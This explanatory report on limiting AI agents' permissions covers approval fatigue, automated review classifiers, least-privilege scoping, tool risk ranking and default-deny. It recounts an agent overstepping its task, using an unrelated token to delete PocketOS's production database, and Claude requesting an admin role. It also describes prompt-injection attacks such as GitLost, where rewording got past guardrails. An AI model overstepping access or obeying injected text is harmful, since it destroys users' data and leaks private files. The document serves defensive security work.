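- 62% of users had either bypassed the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

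Many of the hand-made rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a language interpreter such as Python to run anything, which it considers nearly equivalent to allowing any command. These seem to be shares of all active users, in which case almost every hand-made rule is broad. A Python program can do almost anything the developer's account can do, so a rule that allows Python to run anything removes most of the restriction. A developer who writes such a rule after the thirtieth prompt to run the same tests probably thinks of it as permission to run tests.

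Security researchers call this loss of attention approval fatigue, and other studies have found it too. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that 13 of its 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them, users had set the agent to run everything without asking, to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for instance by showing a command that runs a script but not what the script would do.

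A strict policy can therefore leave an agent with more access than a moderate one. Suppose the shop requires approval for every shell command. After a week of constant prompts, the developer allows all commands, and the agent can now delete files without approval. If the shop had allowed the test suite and the code formatter and required approval for everything else, the developer might have seen five prompts a day and kept the rule.

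Knowing the risks doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving agent actions. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of their respondents often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61%. It was 70% among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who weren't. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The adjustment matters because people who use agents more may both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

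### What people catch

An approval rate doesn't measure how many dangerous commands people miss, so Anthropic tested this directly. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

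The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Auto mode, an automated check built into Anthropic's Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed 6 that they had stopped. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode did equally well throughout.

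Anthropic was studying its own product and had a commercial reason to want a good result. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose, and they may have wanted to finish the session. The developer of a live payment system would probably be more careful. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is very large, and these objections together might shrink it without reversing it.

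Human review can work better than this under other conditions. In Yan's study, people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the assigned task. They saw only 18 prompts, in plain language, and the unwanted actions were mostly easy to recognise, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Fewer prompts did not make people stricter. Those who answered ten approved 46% of the unwanted actions, against 40% for those who answered all 18. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, so this result doesn't contradict the decline Anthropic saw after 50.

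Sessions that bypass approval prompts reduce the protection further. If a quarter of sessions show no prompts and people stop 13.6% of dangerous commands in the rest, the prompts stop only about one dangerous command in ten overall. This rough estimate applies the testers' results to ordinary users and assumes dangerous commands are equally common in both kinds of session.

### Sandboxes and narrow allowlists

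Developers can reduce the number of prompts by letting the agent work freely in a sandbox and requiring permission only when it needs something outside, such as internet access. They seem comfortable with this approach. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because developers must configure each new capability and anything that needs access to the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that the safety of automatic approval inside a sandbox depends on how well the sandbox is configured. If a developer mounts a folder of customer records in the sandbox by mistake, the agent can change those records without asking for approval.

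A narrow allowlist approves specific harmless calls in advance, such as the command that runs the tests. It can remove most repetitive prompts in a project whose routine commands rarely change. But people tend to write broad rules, as the Claude Code data show, and someone has to update the list when the commands change.

*Options, Not Clicks* presents ConLeash, a system meant to make a narrow rule as easy to choose as a broad one. One click on "Always Allow" covers only calls within a particular boundary, whereas in the comparison system it allowed every use of the tool. The user study had only 16 participants, so it is weak evidence of how people would behave over months of real work.

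People may also be reluctant to commit to a rule in advance. Participants in Yan's study who set standing rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They therefore still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they saw. The share of unwanted actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who had no rules and reviewed each action individually. Yan recruited some participants in this comparison later and without random assignment, and the reason for the difference isn't clear. The result still suggests that letting people write their own rules won't reliably make an agent safer.

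### Automated review of each call

Claude Code's auto mode hands most approval decisions to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block a tool call. Claude Code allows some calls without review, such as reading files and editing them inside the project, where version control makes changes easy to inspect and undo. Other calls, including most shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls, so persuasive text from the agent or a web page can't influence it directly.

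The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, the second reasons about the call more carefully and may allow it. Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than its user had authorised.

| Check | Harmless calls blocked | False blocks per 200 harmless calls reviewed | Unauthorised actions missed |
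|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 17 | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 0.8 | 17% |

Over 200 reviewed calls, the second stage cuts the expected number of false blocks from 17 to 0.8. Most of these interrupt only the agent, which receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to proceed. Claude Code asks the developer to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. With the first stage alone, false blocks by themselves would reach the limit of twenty after about 235 calls.

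The drawback is the 17% miss rate, or about nine of the 52 cases. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses it examined, Anthropic found that the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. AmPermBench, an independent stress test cited by Yan, also found that automated permission systems missed some escalations when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

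Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how often an agent tries something dangerous. If this happens once in every 100 sessions, each with 200 reviewed calls, the second stage would let through one extra dangerous action in about 960 sessions and prevent about 15,600 false blocks over those sessions. That is clearly worthwhile for work on a test copy of the shop's website, but it may not be where a single command could permanently erase customer records. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

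Cursor, a rival coding agent, uses a similar check called Auto-review. Its classifier can open files before it decides, which helps when a command only names a script and the risk depends on the script's contents. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and interrupts about 7% of chats at least once. Some of Cursor's enterprise customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked, a figure that can't be compared with the 7% because that counts chats. Cursor describes its data as early and doesn't report how many blocks were wrong or how many dangerous actions got through.

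Gomes and McPeak also looked for cases in which the classifier answered the same question differently, such as allowing a call six times and blocking it four times. They treated this as a sign that the policy needed clearer wording. Unlike a fixed allowlist, an inconsistent classifier could block a command today that it allowed yesterday, with no change to the rules, which would make failed calls harder to diagnose.

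Anthropic reports that among its team and enterprise customers, users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). This is again a vendor's figure for its own product, and the teams and users chose the mode themselves. Developers who already gave their agents long tasks had the most reason to turn it on, and they might have submitted more pull requests anyway. The count also doesn't measure the size or quality of the pull requests. Fewer interruptions probably let people finish more work, but 25% is not a good estimate of how much more.

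The same problem affects Anthropic's comparison of real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. People may choose manual approval for their riskiest work, which would produce a gap like this even if both methods were equally safe.

### Permissions derived from the task

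Zhu and colleagues' system, MiniScope, relies on OAuth, the standard that lets people give one application access to their account in another. A service such as Gmail divides access into OAuth scopes, each authorising a set of operations, and publishes which scopes each operation accepts. MiniScope uses these lists to work out the smallest permission that covers the agent's plan, without hand-written rules or a model's judgement.

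The choice isn't always obvious, because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations can run under more than one scope. MiniScope gives each scope *v* a cost, which is the number of operations it authorises, and sets *x*ᵥ to 1 if it selects the scope and 0 if it doesn't. It then minimises

Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

on the condition that at least one selected scope authorises each planned call. Suppose a task has to list calendars and read events. A broad scope that authorises 12 operations would cover both, but so would two narrow ones that authorise 4 and 5. MiniScope picks the narrow pair, at a cost of 9, and asks the user to approve any part of it that the agent doesn't already have.

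In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email, and the email contains a hidden instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan. MiniScope then has to ask the user for full access to the mailbox, which gives them a chance to notice that something is wrong and refuse.

The calculation adds only 1 to 6% to the time a task takes, not counting the user's decisions. To estimate how often users would have to decide, Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests, about 500 in all. Between 18% and 60% of the requests needed confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. One user, played by a language model, had to confirm about a quarter as often as under a system that asks about each operation separately. At eight seconds per decision, confirmations would take 12 to 40 minutes over the three months, which most people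 would probably accept.

These results come from invented requests and simulated users. MiniScope relies on people to judge its permission questions correctly, and the evidence on approval fatigue gives some reason to doubt that they will. It also doesn't restrict what the agent does within a scope that the user has granted, so an agent with permission to send email can send it to the wrong person.

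Some tasks have no single smallest permission. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. It found more than one least-privilege option for 3.2% of the Google tasks and for 29.8 to 33.3% of those on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's cloud services. The options for a task always authorised different operations. MiniScope would choose the one that authorises fewer operations, but a permission to delete email can do more damage than ten permissions to read it. Developers can replace MiniScope's formula with one that penalises deletion more heavily, but they would first have to decide how much worse deletion is.

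## Starting with the highest-risk tools

The usual advice for a deployer who can't restrict every tool at once is to start with the tools that could do the most damage. This is easy to follow when one tool deletes databases and another checks the weather. Most tools fall somewhere in between, so the deployer has to judge, for example, whether sending an email is riskier than reading a customer's address.

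### What makes a tool risky

A high-risk tool is one whose misuse could cause severe, wide or irreversible harm. The shop could compare its tools on six properties.

| Property | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Saving a draft reply | Sending the reply |
| Severity | Refunding a $60 kettle | Refunding a $6,000 order |
| Breadth of effect | Correcting one order | Changing every price in the shop |
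| Privilege | A credential that can only read orders | A credential that can create administrators |
| Outside reach | A note that only staff can see | An email to any address |
| Exposure to untrusted content | Reading the shop's own price list | Reading messages from strangers |

Exposure to untrusted content mainly affects how likely misuse is, while the other properties mainly affect how much damage it does. A tool that reads customers' messages can't delete anything, but it can expose the agent to prompt injection. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, ranks prompt injection as the most severe on its list of risks for coding agents.

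Whether an action can be undone depends partly on the service behind the tool. A wrong deletion is a nuisance if the shop's database keeps deleted orders for a week, but it can be permanent if the database erases them at once.

### Published rating schemes

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (April 2025) recommends rating each tool's risk as low, medium or high. The factors include whether the tool can write or only read, whether its effects are reversible, which account permissions it needs, and how much money is at stake. A high rating can trigger an automated check before the tool runs, or a handover to a person. OpenAI's examples of actions that need human oversight are cancelling orders, authorising large refunds and making payments, at least until the deployer has more confidence in the agent. The guide has no rule for combining the factors, so two teams could easily rate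 the same tool differently.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* defines three tiers of risk. Low-risk tools only read data or change nothing beyond the agent's own working state. Medium-risk tools change the user's data in ways that are easy to reverse, such as moving a file. High-risk tools do something that is irreversible, visible to outsiders or able to transfer value, so sending an email is in the same tier as deleting a file. Two people rated the tools separately and agreed to use the higher rating wherever they differed. They disagreed, for instance, about updating a calendar event, which sounds harmless but could cause harm if the event is a legal deadline.

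Both schemes treat reading as safer than writing, which can underrate the risk of tools that handle private data. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to score the risk of real tool calls from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores for groups of similar calls. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, while deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. The scores are only rough comparisons, but the order makes sense because developers can usually roll back a bad fix, while a hospital can't undo the disclosure of a patient's diagnosis.

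OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) rates the whole deployment by its "effective blast radius", the harm that remains possible with the controls in place. Its "maximum completed effect" is the worst outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make another decision. The shop's refund tool is high-risk under the 2025 guide because it moves money, but with the $500 limit per ticket, the shop can lose at most $500 on one ticket without a colleague's approval. The remaining harm is a better guide to what to restrict next than the harm the tool could do without limits.

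AWS also has a scheme that assigns one level to the whole agent and then sets security controls to match. This is quicker than rating every tool, but it doesn't help the shop decide whether to restrict the refund tool or the order lookup first.

### The argument for starting with the riskiest tools

The usual advice rests on four claims:

1. A small share of an agent's actions accounts for most of the harm it could do.
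2. The deployer can identify those actions beforehand.
3. Friction grows with the number of calls that the deployer restricts.
4. Staff don't have time to restrict everything carefully at once.

If all four claims are true, restricting the riskiest tools first should prevent the most harm for each hour lost to the restrictions. All four are plausible, but each needs qualification.

### Few calls are irreversible

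Dangerous actions appear to be rare. The best evidence is Anthropic's analysis of 998,481 tool calls, sampled at random from the traffic of customers who build on its models. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

If this share is typical, a deployer can save a lot of time by reviewing only irreversible calls. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 calls a week and a person takes eight seconds, the average in Yan's study, to approve each one. Approving every call would take 22 hours a week, while approving only the irreversible ones would take about 11 minutes.

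The figure warrants caution because it comes from one provider and Claude assigned the labels. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data, though they checked the labels against internal data where they could. Sampling by call also gives extra weight to jobs with many calls, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where a single job can involve hundreds of small edits. An agent that mostly answers customers would probably make irreversible calls more often. Safeguards may also have kept some irreversible calls out of the sample, since about 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one.

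A more basic problem is that whether a call is irreversible doesn't determine whether it is harmful. Emails to customers can't be unsent, but most do no damage. Claude also judged each call in isolation, so a damaging series of ordinary calls would look harmless. Vinay Thakker, the chief technology officer of KloudStax, describes such a series in a Help Net Security interview, *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*. Agents on one engineer's account spent roughly $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in about 36 hours. Thakker doesn't give the details, but the bill presumably came from many routine purchases, most of which someone could have cancelled in time. A spending limit would have caught these purchases, but a rule for irreversible actions would have missed them.

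So a few kinds of action probably account for most sudden, severe losses. It is much less clear whether the same is true of losses that build up through repetition. The 0.8% figure doesn't measure either kind of loss.

### Tools that contain many other tools

A rating for each tool works well when the tool does only one thing, but a shell runs any command the agent types. Anthropic's severity scale for harmful actions runs from 0 for overwriting a scratch file, through 7 for deleting rows from a live database, to 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. If the machine holds powerful enough credentials, an agent could do all three through one shell. A browser has the same problem, because an agent can use the same click tool to open a news article or confirm a bank transfer.

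The deployer has to rate each shell command with its arguments, rather than the shell as a whole. Rating the whole shell by its worst possible command would make every test run a high-risk call, and rating it by its usual command would let dangerous commands through. OpenAI makes a similar point about familiar services, where searching tickets, changing records and administering the whole system carry very different risks even though one connection provides them all.

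Sometimes even the name of the operation is too coarse a basis for rating risk. Anthropic reports that an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to grant a cloud role with full administrative control over the account. The employee had asked for a role to be granted, so the danger lay only in which role Claude chose. Claude Code's automated check detected the mismatch and blocked the call. Rating the role-granting tool "medium" would have been wrong for both roles, since one lets the holder view invoices and the other lets them take over the account.

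The same applies to uploading code with Git. Pushing to the team's private repository is routine, but the same push to a public repository leaks the code. Anthropic therefore gave its classifier information about whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

A correct rating can also become outdated. OpenAI warns that an update may add a write action to a connector that previously only read data. It recommends blocking new actions until their owner has reviewed them, so someone has to keep the ratings current after the first review.

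### A production database deleted in nine seconds

An incident at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, shows how a deployer's list can miss a dangerous permission. On 24 April 2026, the company's founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. He reported that the agent took one call and nine seconds to delete the company's production database (the live one its customers relied on) and all the backups stored with it.

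*A 9-Second API Call Took Down a Startup's Saturday Morning Operations* (2026) describes an agent assigned a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and looked for a fix on its own initiative. It found an access token in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web domains at Railway, the company's hosting provider, but it also worked for every other operation, including deletion.

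Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, confirmed that the agent had found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume. Railway's system accepted the request because the token was valid, as it would have for an engineer. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered the data, so the lasting loss was much smaller than it first seemed.

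Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. This is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation of its actions whether or not it is true. The main facts are better supported, because Crane and Railway agree that the agent deleted the database through Railway's interface, even though they had reason to blame each other.

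If PocketOS had ranked its agent's tools the day before, "delete the production database" would probably not have been on the list, because the agent sent that request with `curl`, a general program for contacting web addresses. A reviewer who found the token it used might well have rated it low-risk, because the token was meant for managing domains. To find this danger, someone would have had to check what every credential within the agent's reach could do.

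Several limits could have prevented the deletion. Railway could have offered a token that worked only for domains, or PocketOS could have kept the token off the machine. A command allowlist without `curl` would have stopped this particular request. Each limit can also block or complicate legitimate work, though probably only a little.

Two other measures would have reduced the damage without refusing any calls. PocketOS could have kept a backup that the agent's credentials couldn't reach, and Railway could have delayed the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* quotes Railway's explanation that a deletion from its website dashboard could already be undone for 48 hours, while one made through its programming interface took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. A deployer should look for fixes like these before restricting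 a dangerous tool, because they reduce the damage the tool can do with almost no inconvenience to the people who use it.

### What friction depends on

The friction a rule causes depends more on how many calls it blocks or delays than on how many it covers. If the shop limits the order lookup to the customer whose ticket is open, the rule applies to every lookup but delays almost none. Removing a tool that the agent never uses causes no friction.

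A rule for rare calls can still interrupt many tasks. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible and they are spread evenly, a job of 50 calls has about a one in three chance of containing at least one. Irreversible calls are also often the purpose of the job. A shop's support agent may look up an order and read three messages before it sends a reply or issues a refund, and if the shop blocks that last call, the earlier ones were useless. Restricting only the riskiest calls still reduces speed and reliability far less than restricting all of them, but the advantage is smaller when measured by interrupted tasks.

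Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* cites McKinsey figures that 80% of organisations have adopted AI while only 10% have governance for it. These figures don't prove that a lack of staff time is the obstacle, since some organisations may not have tried to set up governance. The need for an order also depends on how many tools there are. The order hardly matters for the shop, which could review five tools in an afternoon, but a company with 50 agents and hundreds of tools needs to decide which to review first.

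### Ranking five restrictions

Even if all four claims were true, the argument wouldn't quite support starting with the highest-risk tool. It supports starting where a restriction prevents the most harm for the friction it adds:

priority = expected harm avoided ÷ friction added

The expected harm is the chance of misuse multiplied by the loss it would cause. The table applies this formula to five restrictions for the shop's agents. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity each restriction prevents all the misuse it targets.

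| Restriction | Chance of misuse per month | Loss | Harm avoided per month | Friction per month | Harm avoided per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block deletion of the live database | 0.2% | $400,000 | $800 | 1 hour | $800 |
| Limit order lookup to the open ticket | 1% | $20,000 | $200 | 0.5 hours | $400 |
| Approve refunds above $500 | 20% | $2,000 | $400 | 3.3 hours | $120 |
| Approve emails to new addresses | 3% | $10,000 | $300 | 5 hours | $60 |
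| Approve every shell command | 2% | $50,000 | $1,000 | 20 hours | $50 |

Restricting the shell comes last because approving every command takes 20 hours a month. A shop that ranked its tools by risk alone would start there, since the shell has the highest expected harm. The order lookup has the lowest expected harm of the five tools, and many schemes would rate it low because it only reads data, but restricting it comes second because it takes so little time.

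Where the shell ranks depends heavily on how it is restricted. Suppose the shop instead uses a sandbox and a short allowlist, which prevent four fifths of the harm and take 2.5 hours a month to maintain. That avoids $800 of harm a month, or $320 per hour of maintenance, and moves the shell up to third place. A deployer who finds a dangerous tool at the bottom of the list should look for a restriction that takes less time to maintain before leaving the tool unrestricted.

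The loss from a deleted database is the least certain number in the table. The shop might lose $20,000 in staff time and missed sales if the backups work, or $2 million if they don't. At the lower figure, blocking deletion avoids only $40 in losses per hour of friction and drops to last place, but at the higher figure it avoids $4,000 and ranks first by a wide margin.

If the shop thinks there is a 5% chance that the backups will fail, the average loss is $119,000 and the restriction ranks second, at about $240 an hour. It ranks first if the chance is above about 9%. Few shops could say whether their figure is 2% or 20% unless they have recently tried to restore a backup. A trial restore would improve the ranking more than a long discussion of the other numbers, and might reveal a fault the shop can repair.

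Averages also don't reflect that the shop may not survive a $2 million loss. An owner may reasonably restrict the database first even if its average loss is a little lower, because the business can recover from a bad month of refunds.

### Refusing everything by default

The main alternative is default-deny for every tool from the start. The best reason for it is that people may never add the limits they postpone. Once an agent has had broad access for six months, people rely on it in their work, and nobody is sure which permissions it needs. Any new limit may then break a task immediately, and whoever proposed it will be blamed for that but get little credit for any accident it might prevent later.

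Microsoft describes the same tendency when it warns that temporary access becomes permanent without an expiry mechanism. The broad rules that Claude Code's users write suggest that permissions loosen over time. The list is also easiest to write at the beginning, when the agent has few tools and no one depends on it.

Default-deny also protects against dangers that nobody listed, whereas a ranking fails when a serious risk is missing from it, as at PocketOS. But default-deny wrongly blocks more actions, and OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push users towards tools with less oversight. A team in a hurry may also write allow rules so broad that default-deny blocks very little.

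OpenAI's 2025 guide advises teams to start with guardrails for known risks and add more as they discover new failures, though it also calls for strict access controls. OpenAI's 2026 paper suggests limiting a new agent to a clearly defined purpose and expanding its access as evidence accumulates that the limits work. If a team loses interest partway through expanding access, users will complain that the agent has too little, but if it loses interest partway through tightening access, quite possibly nobody will notice that the agent has too much.

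### Combining default-deny with a ranking

Guidance from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, uses both approaches for different purposes. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of SANS wrote it with three AWS specialists. They consider default-deny on tool calls the most critical design pattern for securing agents, Help Net Security reports. In their design, a policy engine evaluates each call by what it touches and what would happen if it went wrong. A person reviews high-impact actions however confident the system is, while low-impact actions run unattended if the system is highly confident.

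Rittenhouse and Johnson advise companies to set up monitoring for their highest-risk agents first, and to collect at least 30 days of data on normal behaviour before tuning the rules that detect unusual activity. The agents keep running during this period, so they need another safeguard. Default-deny can protect them from the first day because it doesn't require knowing what normal behaviour looks like.

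AWS's *Agentic security* applies a similar division to incidents, with automatic containment for some kinds of behaviour and human judgement for others. AWS sells monitoring products and recommends one of them in the same post. Neither account includes test results or measurements of how much harm its guidance prevents, so the guidance is informed opinion about good design.

The shop could combine default-deny with the risk ranking fairly easily. On the first day, it allows the support agent to use the order lookup, refund and reply tools, and the enforcement point blocks everything else. That takes perhaps an hour. The shop then spends its limited time on caps and approvals for the refund tool, which ranks first among the permitted tools because a mistake there costs money.

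### When a short list of forbidden actions is enough

Instead of default-deny, some teams begin with a short list of hard denials, which are actions the enforcement point always refuses, even if the user asks for them. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Administrators can add their own rules.

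Thakker calls such a list a reasonable first step for a team just getting started, but he wouldn't rely on one for an agent with a terminal. In his words, a coding agent "will always find the command you didn't think to forbid." At PocketOS, for example, a rule against Railway's command-line tool wouldn't have blocked `curl`.

For coding agents, Thakker recommends an allowlist enforced by the host program. The agent works in one repository inside a disposable environment that holds no credentials and can reach only a few named hosts. It may run the project's build and test tools, read the Git history and edit files, and it asks before doing anything else. It can propose changes on its own branch but can't merge them, and it can't change its own policy. Thakker would enforce several of these limits outside the command policy, through branch protection in the version-control system and network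 rules in the firewall, so that they still hold if the agent gets around the policy.

A short list of forbidden actions is easiest to justify when an agent has a few narrow tools and only one way to perform each forbidden action. If account deletion is a separate tool and the shop's support agent has no shell or browser, blocking that tool prevents account deletion. The agent should also almost never need the forbidden actions, so that the list causes few wrongful denials. The shop can write such a list and put it in place the same day. The team may then regard the job as finished, so it helps to set a date for replacing the list with default-deny.

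### Revealing a risky tool only when the task needs it

Risk-aware causal gating, the method in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, automatically applies stricter rules to risky tools at each step. The host program shows the agent only the tools that lead towards its goal, and hides a medium- or high-risk tool until the task reaches a state that authorises its use. The model needs no extra training.

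Each tool has a written contract that lists what must be true before the tool runs, what will be true afterwards, its risk level, and any authorisation it requires. For example, if a user asks the agent to answer Dana's email about the budget, the contracts set the order in which the agent searches for the email, reads it, drafts a reply and sends it. The system hides the sending tool until it has recorded that the recipient is confirmed. If the user only wants a summary, the sending tool never appears.

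When several routes lead to the goal, the program chooses the one with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk penalty

A low-risk tool has a penalty of 0, a medium-risk one 1 and a high-risk one 4. The deployer sets λ (lambda), which multiplies these penalties and so controls how many extra steps the agent should take to avoid risk. With λ at 2, one high-risk tool adds 8 to a route's score, so the program chooses a safe route if it is fewer than eight steps longer. If the chosen route reaches a tool that has not been authorised, the program offers a safer tool that can get the authorisation, such as one that asks the user to confirm a payment. If there is no trustworthy way to get it, the program keeps the unauthorised tool hidden and asks for outside help.

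The researchers tested the method on 182 simulated tasks with 100 tools for email, calendars and files. They first replaced the language model with a simple program that followed every injected instruction if the necessary tool was visible. This deliberately pessimistic setup tests the tool list alone.

| Tools shown to the agent | Tasks completed | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% | 100% |
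| Those whose text matched the request | 100% | 100% |
| Those able to run at that step | 100% | 75% |
| Those on the shortest route to the goal | 100% | 25% |
| Risk-aware gating, λ = 0.5 | 89% | 0% |
| Risk-aware gating, λ = 2 | 100% | 0% |

The lower risk penalty, λ = 0.5, blocked more legitimate work than λ = 2. At 0.5, the program chose short routes through dangerous tools, the authorisation check refused those tools, and the task stopped. Half of the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool failed. At 2, the program chose the longer route that obtained authorisation first, and every task finished. A deployer who lowers a risk setting to reduce friction could therefore block more legitimate tasks.

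The researchers also ran seven language models on the 80 tasks they had designed to get an agent to use a risky tool, with three versions of the attack per task. Each model made the attacker's call in 25% of trials with only the shortest-route filter, and in none with risk-aware gating. The gated runs used about 17% more tokens on average, because the agent sometimes needed an extra step to get authorisation.

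The fall from 25% to zero is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers wrote the tasks, the risk ratings and the attacks themselves, and 25% is the share of the 80 tasks that they built with a dangerous shortcut. The seven models got identical scores because the test mostly measured whether a tool was on the list, and no model can call a tool that the host program has made unavailable. The researchers haven't yet tried the method on an independent benchmark such as AgentDojo. The method also doesn't protect a risky tool once the agent is authorised to use it, so an injected instruction could still change the recipient of an email that the agent is allowed to send.

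The method depends above all on where authorisation comes from. When the researchers let injected text mark a recipient as confirmed or a deletion as approved, the attack success rate went back up to 25%. A deployer therefore has to make sure that such confirmations and approvals come only from the user or a verified system record.

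## When harmless tools become risky together

Rating each tool's risk separately can't account for harm that requires several tools. Suppose a software company gives an agent three tools. One reads the company's private files, another reads public web pages, and the third posts comments on a public forum. Each could get a low rating, since the first two change nothing and a moderator can delete a bad comment. But an attacker can write a web page that instructs the agent to open a private file and post its contents, and the agent may obey. The agent has permission to make each of these calls, and someone could copy the file before a moderator deletes the comment.

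No single risk rating fits the comment tool in every agent. Some rating schemes would rate it high-risk because outsiders can see what it posts, but it is nearly harmless in an agent that reads only public pages. It becomes dangerous when the agent can also read the payroll.

### Two tests for dangerous combinations

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, a technique called prompt injection, to make the agent send out the private data. If any of these three conditions is missing, this kind of theft fails.

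A single tool, such as email, can supply all three. The agent can read private messages, receive instructions from anyone, and forward what it finds. The channel for sending data out is also easy to overlook. Willison points out that an agent can leak data by loading an image from a web address or offering the user a link, since the address can contain the stolen text.

Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the three-part combination. Some vendors sell filters that they claim catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. An attacker can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds would be 64%.

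Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's test but differs from it in several ways. It recommends that an agent have no more than two of three similar properties within a session until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection.

| | Willison's test | Meta's Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Theft of private data | Theft, and harmful actions such as disrupting a system |
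| Access | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
| Effect | Communicating externally | Communicating externally or changing anything |
| Unit | The tools an agent combines | One session |
| If all three are present | Avoid the combination | Require supervision, such as human approval |

An agent that reads strangers' bug reports and can restart the company's servers passes Willison's test if it has no access to private data and no way to send any out. It fails Meta's test because an injected instruction could make it take the website down. Meta's test is the better guide for agents that act on important systems, but it is easier to fail because most useful agents change something.

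An agent can pass both tests and still do severe damage by mistake. The deletion of PocketOS's database apparently involved no text from an attacker. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't protect against an agent's own errors or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege. Meta illustrates the rule with hypothetical agents and reports no test of how many attacks it would prevent.

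### A private file in a public comment

GitHub's Agentic Workflows had this combination in 2026. The product has been available since February, according to SC World's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*, and lets teams describe a repository chore in plain language and have an AI agent do it. In July, SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reported that Noma Labs, Noma Security's research arm, had found a way to make such an agent leak private files.

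InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the workflow that Noma tested. Whenever an issue was assigned to someone, the agent read its title and body and posted a comment in response. The agent could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. The researchers opened a public issue that looked like a business request but contained instructions for the agent. The agent then fetched a private repository's README file and posted its contents publicly.

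Noma's research lead, Sasi Levi, said in The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* that the attack required no coding, credentials or access to the organisation. GitHub had guardrails meant to stop such a leak, but a small change of wording got past them. The demonstration used one configuration, so it doesn't show how many organisations were exposed. The conditions for such an attack are common, though. *GitInject* (2026) describes coding agents that read strangers' contributions, hold a token for the repository and post comments that every contributor can see.

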